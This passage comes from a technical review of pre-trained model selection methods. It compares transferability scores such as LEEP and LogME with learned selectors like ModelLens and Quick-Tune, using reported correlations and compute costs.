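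*SHiFT* (2022), a search engine for pre-trained models, adopts the same combination and calls it the most robust choice. That claim relies on these earlier experiments, so it isn't independent support. Renggli and colleagues didn't test NCE, LEEP, H-Score or LogME. Their results support reserving a place on the shortlist for a fixed choice, but don't show that these scores can fill the other places well.

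Cui, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested LEEP directly as part of a two-stage method in *A Two-Phase Recall-and-Select Framework for Fast Model Selection*. They group 30 vision models by their accuracy on past datasets, compute LEEP only for representative models, and estimate it for the others. They then rescale each model's LEEP to run from 0 to 1, multiply it by the model's average past accuracy, and keep the top ten models.

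The second stage trains the ten models briefly, drops at least half, and repeats until one is left. It also uses past training curves to predict which models will perform poorly by the end of training. This took a total of 15 passes through the training data on flowers and 14 on chest X-rays, compared with 120 for training all 30 models for four passes each. That eight-fold reduction does not count the scoring or the 300 earlier training runs that provided the past results.

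The first stage did better than a random shortlist on all four image datasets. On the medical dataset MedMNIST, though, the shortlist needed 15 models, half the pool, to include the best one. The comparison with random shortlists also doesn't separate LEEP's contribution from that of past accuracy.

### Selectors that learn from past results

The simplest way to use past results is to pick the model with the highest average accuracy on earlier datasets. In *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?*, Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested this with 43 vision-language models on 22 tasks, in which the models classified images from written class names without fine-tuning. The simple average had a lower mean selection loss than two more elaborate earlier methods. Giving more weight to past tasks with descriptions and class names similar to those of the new task reduced the loss further.

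They also found that a method that ranks models better overall can still pick a worse one. On traffic signs, one earlier method matched the true top five more closely, but their own method picked the best model. Both earlier methods had an unfair advantage in their original tests, which used results from the target task to choose the methods' inputs. Anyone building a selector from past results needs to exclude the target task's results at every stage.

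*ModelLens* (Cai, Mo and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict model rankings from descriptions of the model and the dataset. It uses a much larger collection of 1.62 million published results, covering about 47,000 models and 9,600 datasets. One part of its score depends only on the model's size and architecture family, and the other on how well the model suits the dataset. The basic version needs no target images, while a second version also uses features extracted from them.

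Cai and colleagues compared it with the older scores on eight image datasets. They describe four of the datasets as familiar to the selectors that learn from past results, and the other four as new to them. The table shows the average of the correlations they report for each group.

| Method | Aircraft, cars, textures, pets (familiar) | Flowers, food, countries, satellite images (new) | All eight |
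|---|---|---|---|
| NCE | 0.59 | -0.07 | 0.26 |
| LEEP | 0.38 | -0.08 | 0.15 |
| H-Score | 0.49 | -0.17 | 0.16 |
| LogME | 0.57 | -0.11 | 0.23 |
| ModelLens, no images | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| ModelLens, with features | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

Without images, ModelLens did worse than LogME on the familiar datasets and much better on the new ones. Adding image features helped on both, so past results and target images seem to provide different information.

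The exact margins are doubtful. The paper labels all the correlations as weighted tau, but 14 of the 16 values for ModelLens are multiples of 1/45, rounded to three decimals. Plain Kendall's tau gives multiples of 1/45 for ten models, while weighted tau usually doesn't. LogME's values on the four familiar datasets don't fit this pattern, so the table may mix the two measures.

Learned selectors are weakest on new models, which have few or no published results. In a larger test without images, ModelLens had a weighted tau of 0.745 on unseen datasets but only 0.402 on newly released models. Scores computed from features don't depend on published results, so they remain useful for recent releases.

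*Quick-Tune* (2023) also learns from earlier training runs, but it chooses the model and its fine-tuning settings together. It predicts how accurate each combination will be and how much computation it will need, and uses partly finished runs to allocate further computation. This avoids rejecting a good model because of badly chosen settings, a risk when every shortlisted model gets only one short trial.
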